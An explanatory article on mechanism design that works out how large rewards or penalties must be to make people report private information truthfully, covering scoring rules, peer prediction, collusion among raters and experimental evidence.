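# Rewarding truthful reports of hidden information in games, and how large the reward must be

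## Hidden information, honest reports and the basic inequality

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several people make choices and each person's result depends on her own choices and the others'. Often one player has private information, which the others cannot observe, such as the lowest price she would take for her house or how sure she is that it will rain. The designer, who sets the rules, usually cannot observe it either and can ask her for it, but she may do better with a false answer. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules give people reason to answer truthfully. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome, and in 1972 he added the question of whether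 self-interested people would send true messages.

A designer can discourage false reports by adding a side payoff to the game, which is a reward or penalty that depends on what the player reports. It works only if the player loses more by lying than they gain. After defining a few terms, we can find how large the side payoff must be with a short calculation.

### An exam that students mark themselves

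*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) starts with a home exam. Students mark their own papers and tell the teacher their scores. They can cheat freely, but the teacher can call some of them into class and test them again. A student's true score is her private information (economists also call it her type), and the score she gives the teacher is her report, whether or not it is true. Her strategy is a plan that specifies a report for every true score she might have. For example, she could always report her true score, or always add ten points to it.

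A student who earned 0 points but reports 10 ends up 10 points better off if nobody tests her again. This is her outside gain, g, the gain from a misreport excluding side payoffs. To deter misreports, the teacher can penalize students whose second test contradicts their report. The penalty is one point multiplied by a number K, the scale, which the teacher can raise or lower.

A student in this exam can work out her best report without considering her classmates, but in most games a player's best report depends on what the others do. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example with two traders. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale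 whenever the buyer's figure is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two figures. Suppose the seller's value is $0 and he expects the buyer to be honest. If he reports $0, he sells at $10 half the time and at $50 the other half, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only when the buyer's value is $100, but at a price of $90, for an average profit of $45. He therefore lies, because doing so brings him an outside gain of $15.

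A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends this to games with private information. Each player does as well as she can on average, given her beliefs about what the others know. A unilateral deviation is a change in one player's strategy while everyone else's stays fixed, and in equilibrium no such change is profitable. A joint deviation is a change of report and action together, by one player or several. In a truthful equilibrium, which Myerson's mediator cannot offer, every player reports honestly and none gains by lying while the others stay honest.

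Rules are incentive compatible if they make honesty worthwhile, but writers differ on how strict the condition should be. Hurwicz required honesty to be a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the others do, while Myerson requires only that it be an equilibrium.

By the revelation principle, if a mechanism has an equilibrium, even one in which players lie, then some mechanism that just asks players for their private information has a truthful equilibrium with the same outcome. Gibbard gave the first version in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium between 1977 and 1981.

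This is why a designer can concentrate on making honesty worthwhile. But the principle guarantees only that a truthful equilibrium exists. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the same mechanism may also have worse equilibria. The extreme case is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports carry no information but no player gains by changing alone.

### How large the penalty must be

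Suppose again that the student earned 0 and reports 10. Let q be the probability that something (here, a second test) contradicts her lie, and let K be her loss if it does. Assume for now that honest reports are never contradicted and that she cares only about her average result. We still have to settle whether she keeps the 10 points once the lie is exposed.

If she keeps them, lying brings g for certain and costs K with probability q, so its average value is g − qK. Honesty brings 0. She has no reason to lie if

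qK ≥ g.

With g = 10 and q = 0.2, this means K ≥ 50.

If the contradiction wipes out the gain, she enjoys g only with probability 1 − q, and lying is worth (1 − q)g − qK on average. Honesty now needs

qK ≥ (1 − q)g.

With the same numbers, 0.2K must be at least 8, so K ≥ 40. The two thresholds always differ by g, because losing the gain is a penalty of that size. At the threshold she is indifferent, so a designer who wants her to strictly prefer the truth must set K slightly above it.

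| Chance of contradiction (q) | K needed if the liar keeps a gain of 10 | K needed if she loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 990 |

Both forms appear in the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, modelled an offender who receives the income from an offence either way and pays a penalty if convicted. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, also presents a 1973 version by Brown and Reynolds, in which a convicted offender is punished and gains nothing.

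The home exam belongs with Brown and Reynolds, since the teacher does not let a cheat keep the false grade. If the teacher wants no honest student to get more than she earned, Meir and colleagues set the chance of a second test at the reported score divided by the sum of that score and the penalty. With a penalty of 40, that chance is 0.2 for a report of 10, as above, and 0.6 for a report of 60. Every lie then averages 0 points. If the teacher instead gives everyone at least 5 points without a check, the chance of testing a student who reports 10 falls to 0.1, but students who earned less than 5 get more than they deserve. Meir and colleagues prove that no mechanism that makes honesty dominant, never punishes an honest student and respects a fixed cap on the penalty improves on this family of schedules in both testing and accuracy.

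In theory, a designer can check almost nobody if the punishment is severe enough, as in the bottom row of the table. Becker points out that for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about averages, only the probability of punishment multiplied by its size matters, so a state could save money on police by lowering the probability and raising the punishment. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) show in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* that with fines 100 times the largest difference any outcome could make to a player, a designer facing 1,000 players need check only 10 of them on average. They also doubt that anyone could enforce such fines. Often the largest possible punishment is much smaller. If the teacher may only cancel a false grade, K is 0, and without a generous minimum grade the inequality holds only when q is 1, so every student who claims any points has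 to sit the test again.

People may not treat q and K as interchangeable either. Most of the studies Eide surveys find that a higher probability of punishment deters crime, and that greater severity also does, but less strongly. Becker took this difference as a sign that offenders enjoy risk, but Eide notes that the conclusion does not follow in Brown and Reynolds's version, so the reason is unsettled. These findings about crime may not carry over to reports in a game, but they are some reason to be wary of a scheme that relies on a huge K and a tiny q.

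The basic inequality relies most heavily on the assumption that honest reports are never contradicted. But tests are noisy, and an honest student can have a bad day. Suppose honest reports are contradicted with probability 0.05 and false ones with probability 0.2, and the liar keeps her gain of 10. An honest student now loses 0.05K on average, so lying adds only 0.15K to the expected loss. K must therefore be at least 10/0.15, or about 67, where 50 was enough before. If honest and false reports were contradicted equally often, no K would be large enough, because raising it would increase the expected loss equally for both.

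For the same reason, a flat payment for reporting does not make honesty more attractive. If every student receives 100 for handing in a score, a student who earned 0 gets 100 if she reports honestly and 110 minus the penalty she expects if she lies. The difference is the same as it was without the payment. A flat payment can persuade someone to take part, which is sometimes worth paying for, but it cannot affect what she reports once she does.

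### Best if the others are honest, or best whatever they do

An incentive can "dominate" the gain from lying in two senses. It may outweigh the gain when the other players are honest, which is enough for a truthful equilibrium, or it may make honesty best whatever the others do, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. The two senses coincide in the exam because no student's grade depends on another's report. In other games, the gain g and the probability of contradiction q can both depend on what the others report. Suppose a liar gains 10 either way, but is contradicted with probability 0.2 when the others are honest and 0.1 when they lie too. Then K = 50 supports a truthful equilibrium, but a dominant strategy requires K = 100. If q drops to 0 when the others lie, no K makes honesty a dominant strategy, though a truthful equilibrium is still possible.

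In Myerson's trading example, the mediator can restore honesty by changing the plan. When exactly one trader claims to be hard to please, the mediator recommends the sale only five times in six, at a price that leaves the keener trader a profit of $20. As a result, there is a 1-in-12 chance that a worthwhile sale falls through. A seller with a value of $0 averages $33.33 whether he is honest or lies, so honesty is just an equilibrium. These averages are taken over what the buyer might report. If the seller learns before he reports that the buyer has admitted to a value of $100, honesty brings him $50 and lying brings five-sixths of $80, about $66.67. Myerson says in a footnote that the plan's success depends on the two traders talking to the mediator separately.

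A dominant strategy has no such weakness. The blogger badger (2014), in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, describes two housemates, Jack and Jill, who must decide whether to paint a room for $300. Each writes down what the painting is worth to them. If the two figures add up to at least $300, they paint, and each pays $300 minus the other's figure. Jack's true value is $120. If he writes $150 and Jill writes $160, they paint and he pays $140 for something worth $120 to him, so he would have done better to write $120. If Jill writes $200, they paint whether he writes $120 or $150, and he pays $100 either way. He can never gain by overstating his value, and a similar check rules out understating it, so he need not guess what Jill will write. The drawback is that the housemates' payments can fall short of the cost. With reports of $150 and $200, they pay $100 and $150,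 and someone else must cover the remaining $50.

Dominance usually requires a larger fine, since the condition has to hold in every case and not only on average. Ferraioli and Ventre use an even stricter standard, meant for people who find it hard to reason through what others might do. They compare the outcome of a lie with the worst outcome an honest player could get, and show that the fine must be at least that difference divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a lie brings 30, honesty would have brought 20 in the same circumstances, honesty could at worst bring 0, and the chance of detection q is 0.2. For a truthful equilibrium, the gain from the lie is 10, so a fine of 50 is enough. Under Ferraioli and Ventre's standard, the gain is 30, so the fine must be at least 150.

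### Paying for a probability

Some private information is a degree of belief, which a single event cannot disprove. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have been honest. A designer can reward honesty with a proper scoring rule, which pays the forecaster so that, on average, no other forecast pays more than her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other forecast pays less on average.

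Some payments that look sensible reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster's payment equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event has probability 0.7, she expects an honest forecast to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. She expects a forecast of 1 to earn 0.7, so she does best by claiming to be certain.

The quadratic rule repairs this. It comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Write 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The forecaster's penalty is the square of the distance between her forecast and what happened. If she believes 0.7 and says 0.7, her average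 penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If she reports 0.9, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1. The truthful report has the lowest expected penalty, and a lie adds the square of its distance from her belief, which is 0.04 for a report that is off by 0.2 and 0.09 for one that is off by 0.3. This holds in general, as *LLM eBay* (2026) notes in a proof that the rule is strictly proper.

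Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number or adding an amount that does not depend on the forecast. The added amount is the flat payment, and the multiplier is the scale K. K makes no difference to a forecaster with nothing else at stake, because the truth is her best forecast at any K above 0. It matters once she can gain elsewhere from a false forecast. For example, if she believes 0.7 but would gain 10 from somewhere else by saying 0.9, K must be at least 250 to stop her, because the lie lowers her expected reward from the rule by only 0.04K.

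All of this assumes that the designer eventually learns whether it rained and can score the forecast against that outcome. If the designer never learns the outcome, the closest substitute is peer prediction, which scores one player's report by how well it predicts another player's report or action.

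## Buyers who rate a plumber

A website that publishes buyers' ratings of plumbers has no other record of whether a job went well, so it can only compare one buyer's rating with another's. Peer prediction bases a buyer's payment on this comparison. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) proposed it for buyers' feedback, and their *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005) became the starting point for later work.

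The method relies on a buyer's own experience changing what she expects of other buyers. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014; first published in 2009) gives the example of Alice, who needs a plumber. A good plumber satisfies a customer 90% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time. Alice picks Bob and thinks he is good with probability 0.8. Everyone, including the website, knows these numbers. Before Bob starts work, Alice expects to be satisfied with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

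If Bob does well, the probability that he is a good plumber rises to 0.72/0.75 = 0.96. Alice then thinks the next customer will be satisfied with probability 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.87. If Bob does badly, the probability that he is good falls to 0.08/0.25 = 0.32, and the probability that the next customer will be satisfied falls to 0.39.

Alice's rating therefore implies a forecast of the next customer's rating, and the website can score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. It treats "good" as a forecast of 0.87 and "bad" as a forecast of 0.39. The distance between the two is 0.48, so under the quadratic rule a lie costs Alice 0.48² × K on average if the next customer is honest. She has no reason to lie when

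0.48² × K ≥ g, or K ≥ 4.34g.

This is the basic inequality with 0.48² in place of the probability of contradiction. For a much wider class of games, *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) defines the expected advantage of the true prediction over a false one, which it calls the "peer-information divergence", and the minimal weight that a designer must put on the peer score.

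If Alice could learn nothing about the next customer's experience from her own, the distance would be 0 and no K would be large enough. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for honest grading that failed for this reason. It scored each grader against a number constructed to be independent of what she had seen, so always giving the same grade could earn her at least as high a score as grading honestly.

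### The cheapest payments

Jurca and Faltings look for the cheapest payments that keep Alice honest. They rule out fines because most websites cannot collect them. In their example, Alice earns $2.62 if she and the other customer both say "bad", $1.54 if both say "good", and nothing if their ratings differ.

| Alice's experience | Expected payment for "good" | Expected payment for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
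| Good | 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60 |

Honesty beats lying by $1 after either experience. That margin has to be at least Alice's outside gain, g.

To find the payments for any g, write B for the payment when two "bad" ratings match and G for the payment when two "good" ratings match. The two honesty constraints are

0.87G − 0.13B ≥ g (after good work)

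0.61B − 0.39G ≥ g (after bad work).

Two honest customers both say "good" with probability 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.6525, and both say "bad" with probability 0.25 × 0.61 = 0.1525. The website therefore wants to minimize 0.6525G + 0.1525B subject to the two constraints and to B and G not being negative. This is a linear programme, a problem of minimizing a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. The full version also lets the website pay for ratings that disagree, but the cheapest solution sets those payments to zero. At the minimum both constraints hold with equality. If p is the next customer's chance of satisfaction after good work and r is the same chance after bad work, then

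B = g(p + r)/(p − r) = g × 1.26/0.48 = 2.625g

G = g(2 − p − r)/(p − r) = g × 0.74/0.48 = 1.54g.

With a margin of $1, an honest report costs the website about $1.40 on average. These payments are the quadratic rule in another form. The website gets exactly B and G if it sets K at 4.34g and adds an amount that depends only on the other customer's rating, chosen so that the lower of Alice's two possible payments is zero.

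The payment for "bad" is higher because bad work is rarer. If the website paid the same amount for any match, a dissatisfied Alice would gain little from honesty, since the next customer would still be satisfied 39% of the time. The website would have to pay $4.55 per match for her to expect $1 more from honesty than from lying, and an honest report would cost it $3.66 on average.

Both payments grow in proportion to g. Suppose some of Bob's customers are friends of a rival plumber and would each gain $200 by giving a false rating. The website must then pay $525 for matching "bad" ratings and $308 for matching "good" ones, or about $281 per honest report. It must offer these payments to every customer because it can't tell which ones are friends of a rival. If the website knows that customers are tempted only to call good work bad, it needs the $200 margin only after good work, and the cost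 falls to about $191 per honest report.

Comparing each rating with several others also saves money. The cheapest scheme then pays a customer only if all the others agree with her. With four customers, it pays her $3.27 when all say "bad" and $1.55 when all say "good". An honest report costs about $1.15 on average, for the same $1 margin.

The derivation requires the website to know what Alice believed before Bob arrived. Suppose a friend recommended him and she was 95% sure he was good. If he does bad work, she still thinks the next customer will be satisfied with probability 0.67. Under the same payments, she expects $1.03 for saying "good" and $0.87 for saying "bad", so she does better by hiding the bad job.

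### When everyone says "bad"

Even if the website has the right numbers, honesty is only one of several equilibria. If all the other customers always say "bad", Alice earns $2.62 for saying "bad" and nothing for saying "good", whatever Bob did. If everyone always says "good", each earns $1.54. Both of these uninformative equilibria pay more than the $1.40 that honest customers average, because honest customers sometimes disagree. A larger K does not help, since it multiplies all of these amounts equally.

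Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the truthful equilibrium is typically not the one with the highest expected payoff. Jurca and Faltings show that when each rating is compared with only one other, always saying "good" or always saying "bad" must pay more than honesty.

With at least four customers, the website can remove the equilibria in which everyone always says "good" or everyone always says "bad". To do this, it must pay Alice more for disagreeing when all the others give the same rating. To still reward honest ratings, it must pay her more for "bad" at one mixed result among the others, and more for "good" at another mixed result that has more "good" ratings. With three customers, Alice is compared with only two others, and their only mixed result is one of each. With four, she is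 compared with three others, who can produce the two mixed results the website needs.

For the plumber, the formula that Jurca and Faltings prove gives the following payments in dollars, where ε is a very small amount.

| Alice's rating | None of the other three says "good" | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | ε |
| "Good" | ε | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

Alice now earns a substantial amount only if all but one of the others agree with her. An honest report costs about $1.82 on average, compared with $1.15 for the cheapest scheme with four customers. Part of the increase is needed to remove one more equilibrium, in which every customer reports the opposite of her experience. Payments of $7.11 and $5.42 would be enough for a $1 margin but would leave that equilibrium in place.

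Honesty is now the only equilibrium in which all customers follow the same fixed rule, but they can still agree to follow different rules. Suppose three always say "bad" and the fourth always says "good". The three earn $12.37 each. The fourth earns only ε, but she would earn nothing by joining them. Waggoner and Chen proved in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that no peer prediction payment scheme can remove every uninformative equilibrium like this one, because players can always ignore what they saw and play the game that remains.

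The fourth customer has good reason to refuse, since she would earn $1.82 on average if everyone were honest. But if the others can pay her, all four can be better off colluding, because together they collect about $37 that way and about $7 by being honest. Changing the payments would not solve this. Any scheme assigns a total payment to each set of four ratings, and a group that shares its earnings will submit the set with the highest total, whatever Bob did. So will one person who controls all four accounts.

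The website is best protected when at least one customer stays out of the scheme. If it pays ε for unanimous ratings, instead of for contradicting them, and at least one of the four customers is sure to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium for the other three, provided they cannot share their payments. Jurca and Faltings also generated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 raters and calculated the cost of making honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders did. This cost was close to zero when fewer than a third of the raters colluded, and rose exponentially above that. They prove that no payments can do this when more than half the raters collude. One honest rater is enough to deter a person who controls all the other accounts, but the payments can be very large.

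Customers must also not know each other's ratings in advance. If Alice learns that exactly two of the other three will say "good", the website would have to pay her more for "good" if she was satisfied and more for "bad" if she was not. It cannot do both, because the other three ratings are the same either way. Myerson's trading plan had the same weakness.

### If one of them might be honest

The results so far assume that buyers care only about money. *Epistemological Mechanism Design* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) shows that a very small departure from this assumption can remove all the bad equilibria. Its main theorem covers a simpler case in which all players know the truth. Suppose several neighbours watched Bob flood a kitchen, and each must state a probability that he did a bad job. For each of the other neighbours, she pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between their two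 numbers.

If the neighbours are all purely selfish and all know it, they can settle on any number. If everyone else says 0.5, the best reply is 0.5. Suppose instead that a neighbour may be slightly honest, meaning that a false statement bothers her a little. If she expects the others to say 0.5, she says 0.52. A selfish neighbour who thinks there is a 10% chance of facing such a person then does best to say 0.502. Others who expect this raise their numbers too, and the process can stop only when everyone says 1, which is the truth.

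A selfish neighbour who is certain that everyone else is selfish still moves up if she thinks one of them might suspect that someone is honest, or might suspect that someone else suspects it. This reasoning fails only if everyone's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Matsushima and Noda prove that honesty is the unique equilibrium if and only if everyone's selfishness is never common knowledge.

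For the proof, suppose that the lowest number anyone would state in equilibrium is below 1. An honest person would not state it, because she always states a number a little higher than she expects from the others. A selfish person states the average of what she expects from the others, so she would state the lowest number only if she were certain that they would all state it too. She must therefore be certain that they are selfish, certain that they are certain of it, and so on, which makes their selfishness common knowledge.

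The theorem holds however weak the honest motive is and however small K is. There is also good evidence that people have this motive. Matsushima and Noda cite Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, who analyzed 90 studies with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries and found that people gave up a large part of what they could have gained by lying.

Bob's customers are in a harder position, because each sees only her own job. Matsushima and Noda extend the result to private experiences that are positively correlated, if each person thinks the others are more likely than not to share her experience. Alice meets this condition, with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.61. The website asks her for a list of numbers between 0 and 1. It rewards her for making the first number one half, so a selfish customer writes one half, while an honest customer writes a number that leans slightly towards the truth. It rewards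 each later number for matching the direction the others leaned one step earlier. Any lean, however slight, counts as a full "good" or "bad" at the next step, so the honest customers' leanings spread to the selfish ones. If the list is long enough, the last number reveals what each customer saw.

Neither version includes an outside gain, and adding one can reverse the result. If selfish neighbours in the flooded kitchen example gain a little for every point by which they understate the damage, they report slightly below the average they expect, while honest neighbours report slightly above it. If the downward shift is larger on average, the reports drift away from the truth. Raising K shrinks both shifts in the same proportion, so it does not change the direction of the drift. Matsushima and Noda similarly argue that reports still end up close to the truth if motives other than honesty matter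 less than honesty does.

### An experiment with candy

Theory does not determine which equilibrium people will choose. Gao's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Eliciting and Aggregating Truthful and Noisy Information* (2014), tested Jurca and Faltings's payments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Players imagined themselves as children trick-or-treating. They visited a house of type A or type B, with equal probability, and each secretly received a candy. The candy was an M&M with probability 0.2 at house A and 0.7 at house B, and otherwise a gummy bear. A clown then asked each child which candy she had received, and paid her according to her answer and the others'.

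Groups of three or four strangers played for 20 or 30 rounds without talking, though they could see a summary of the others' past answers. Each player received $1 plus their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. After excluding games in which someone lost their connection, Gao had 413 games under four payment rules. She inferred each player's strategy from their answers with a statistical model, and a simpler count of the answers gave almost the same results.

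| Rule | Players | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always give the same answer | Games | Ended honest | Ended uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M) or $1.20 (gummy bear) | 103 | 4 | 52 |
| 2 | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 104 | 4 | 44 |
| 3 | 4 | $0.91 | Not an equilibrium | 103 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | 103 | 0 | 2 |

*The last column counts only equilibria in which each player always gives the same answer.*

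Under the first rule, 47 of the 103 groups ended with everyone always claiming an M&M, the most profitable equilibrium. The second rule paid equally for agreeing on either candy, which Gao hoped would make it harder to coordinate. But 37 groups still settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The third and fourth rules used four players to remove the uninformative equilibria or make them unattractive, as Jurca and Faltings recommend. Groups mostly avoided those equilibria, but none settled on honesty, and most never settled on any fixed pattern.

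In a fifth version, 411 people each played alone and earned $0.90 per round whatever they answered. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao concludes that peer prediction may do harm when honesty is no harder for people than strategic behaviour.

The experiment is strong evidence that players find profitable uninformative equilibria without talking to each other, but weaker evidence that people ignore a good incentive to be honest. Under the fourth rule, a player with a gummy bear who expected honest answers from the others would average $0.39 for the truth and $0.37 for a lie. Few people would notice a two-cent difference over 30 rounds. The comparison with flat pay is imperfect because those players had no group to watch or imitate. Nobody in the experiment had an outside gain, so it does not show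 whether flat pay would keep the rival plumber's friends honest. Gao notes that keeping the same groups together for many rounds may have encouraged coordination, and that telling players about the truthful equilibrium might have changed the results.

She also describes a survey with a more encouraging result. In 2012, John and colleagues anonymously surveyed psychologists about their own questionable research practices, using a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, to encourage honest answers. Psychologists surveyed with this method admitted to more than a control group did. Admitting to bad practice is uncomfortable, so this survey is closer to the situation peer prediction was meant for.

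Ordinary ratings may drift in the way that some groups drifted towards gummy bears. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies people who form a finer impression than "good" or "bad" and must decide where to draw the line. Suppose graders earn a fixed amount for agreeing, and their teacher sets the standard for "good" slightly above the average essay. A grader reading an essay that just meets the standard thinks another grader has only a 48% chance of rating it "good", so she says "bad". This raises the standard in practice, so graders reading slightly better essays face the same choice, and in the end everyone says "bad". Frongillo and colleagues find that a payment rule that also penalizes agreement across unrelated essays can prevent this drift, though the teacher may lose control over where the line settles. The section "Agents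 who learn by changing one thing at a time" covers whether players who learn by trial and error reach honesty at all.

### Buyers who do not care about averages

Alice's $1 margin is an average, which is a good guide to her behaviour only if each extra dollar matters equally to her. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this is often untrue. Some employers pay a bonus only above a certain score, and students who grade each other's work may care more about their letter grade than their exact mark.

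The plumber payments fail in this case too. Suppose the website converts them into points, with 2.62 points for matching "bad" ratings and 1.54 for matching "good" ones. Anyone who scores at least 2 gets a free repair. After good work, Alice can never win the repair by reporting honestly, but if she says "bad", she wins it with probability 0.13. Lying lowers her average score, but she now cares only about winning the repair.

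Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. If the other customers are honest, then for every possible score, honesty must give Alice at least as good a chance of scoring at least that high as any other strategy. This property, called first-order stochastic dominance, makes honesty a best reply for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. They examine three well-known peer prediction rules and find that none has the property without strong assumptions about how the players' experiences are related.

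The website can run a lottery with a single prize, using Alice's score to set her chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with the idea. If both customers say "bad", Alice wins for certain. If both say "good", she wins with probability 1.54/2.62, or 0.59. If they disagree, she wins nothing. After good work, she has a 51% chance of winning if she is honest and a 13% chance if she lies. After bad work, the chances are 61% and 23%. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so anyone who wants the prize should tell the truth.

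However, a lottery adds a lot of luck. If a worker answers 100 questions and the designer pays her according to how often she agrees with someone else, her score reflects her effort fairly well. Turning that score into a single lottery makes her payment ten times less sensitive to her effort, relative to the noise. Running a separate lottery for each small group of questions and averaging the results recovers much of the lost sensitivity.

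Zhang and colleagues also propose a method for yes-or-no questions that needs no lottery. The designer decides in advance how many "yes" and "no" answers to count for each worker. If a worker says "yes" more often than that, the designer changes some of her "yes" answers to "no" at random, and then pays her for agreeing with another worker, so she can't gain by overusing the more common answer. They prove that honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score, as long as the workers' observations are positively correlated. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, based on real data about how people label chemical compounds, this method combined with a threshold bonus required the lowest total pay for a given level of effort. The guarantee doesn't cover questions with more than two answers.

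*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and Schoenebeck, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for rankings. Its method scores each person by how many pairs of items she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. The paper proves that, under several standard models of how people rank things, honesty is best for anyone who wants a higher score.

These guarantees cover only the score, so if Alice also gains g from lying, the prize must be large enough to outweigh that gain. In the plumber lottery, honesty raises her chance of winning by 38 percentage points after either experience. If she cares only about her average payoff, the prize must be worth at least g/0.38, or 2.62g, the same as the larger of the original payments. Otherwise, the website also needs to know how much she values a 38-point better chance at the prize compared with her gain from lying. So far that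 gain has depended only on her own rating, but it may also depend on the overall rating that the website publishes, as in "Reporters who are paid according to the answer".

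## Reporters who are paid according to the answer

Suppose an internet company promises its customers a refund of up to $10 each if the service is slow. Only the customers can observe the speed, so the company asks them and pays each one $10 multiplied by the share who report slow service. If 20% report it, everyone gets $2. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) studies this arrangement.

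With 50 customers, each additional report of "bad" raises everyone's refund by 20 cents, whatever the others have said. Without a side payoff, saying "bad" is therefore a dominant strategy, and the company pays everyone the full $10 however good the service was. With a full refund of R and n reporters, a single misreport brings an outside gain of g = R/n.

### How large the side payoff must be

Goel and colleagues add a form of peer prediction called the peer truth serum. The company compares each customer's report with that of another customer of the same service, chosen at random. If the reports differ, she loses K. If they match, she earns K × (1/s − 1), where s is the share of all other reports, across many similar services, that match hers. If 80% of the other reports are "good" and 20% are "bad", agreeing on "good" earns 0.25K and agreeing on "bad" earns 4K.

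Suppose a customer who received good service thinks another customer of the same service has a 0.832 chance of good service, slightly above the usual 0.8. If the others are honest, her expected side payoff is

K × (0.832/0.8 − 1) = 0.04K for saying "good"

K × (0.168/0.2 − 1) = −0.16K for saying "bad".

Honesty is better by 0.2K. The number multiplying K is δ, which measures how strongly one customer's experience predicts another's:

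δ = 0.832/0.8 − 0.168/0.2 = 0.2.

A lie costs δK and brings in R/n, so honesty is a strict equilibrium if

K > R/(nδ).

With R = 10, n = 50 and δ = 0.2, K must exceed 1. Customers who received bad service need no further incentive, because the refund and the side payoff both reward them for reporting truthfully.

In this example, side payoffs average about 16 cents per customer when K is 1. With an average refund of $2, the company pays about $2.16 per customer instead of $10. The side payoffs total about $8, and they would still total about $8 with 500 customers, because K could then fall to 0.1. The rival plumber's friends in the last section were more expensive to deter because each gained a fixed $200, regardless of the number of other customers.

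The company also needs to know less than the plumber website did. It takes the usual shares of "good" and "bad" from the reports, so it needs only an estimate of δ. If its estimate is too low, it sets K higher than necessary and honesty remains an equilibrium. But if it estimates 0.25 when δ is actually 0.2, it sets K too low, at 0.8, and a reporter gains a net 4 cents by lying. Goel and colleagues show that this error shrinks as the number of reporters grows. The method requires many services that customers expect to be about equally good.

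The condition also relies on each person controlling only a small part of the result. If one person holds 10 of the 50 accounts, each extra "bad" report raises her refund on all ten and brings her $2 instead of 20 cents. K must then exceed 10, even if the company compares her reports only with other people's.

The reward needed also depends on the refund rule. Many contracts pay no refund until complaints reach a threshold. Faltings argues in *Using Incentives to Obtain Truthful Information* that with many users, only a large coalition could shift the average enough to win such a refund, so a modest side payment keeps individuals honest. But a customer who knows that her report will be the one that reaches the threshold gains the whole $10 by lying, so K must exceed 50. Goel and colleagues prove their result for a refund that rises steadily with the share of complaints, and say that thresholds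 give different results.

### When everyone still says "bad"

The side payoff makes honesty an equilibrium, but everyone saying "bad" is still an equilibrium. If every report on every service is "bad", s is 1 and agreement earns K × (1/1 − 1) = 0. The rule also pays 0 for an answer that nobody else has given, so a customer who says "good" would get no side payoff and would lower her refund by 20 cents.

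This equilibrium pays each customer $10, compared with about $2.16 for honesty. Without the refund, it would be unattractive because the peer truth serum would pay nothing for it and a little for honesty. Goel and colleagues prove that as long as this equilibrium exists, a side payoff can make honesty more profitable only if the company pays out more than the full refund.

A few customers who always tell the truth can remove it. Suppose 10% are honest and everyone else says "bad". Then only 8% of reports are "good", so agreeing on "good" earns 11.5K. A customer who received good service thinks another customer will say "good" with probability 0.0832, and her expected side payoff is still 0.04K for saying "good" and slightly below 0 for saying "bad". The difference is now 0.0435K, so K must exceed 4.6 for her to tell the truth.

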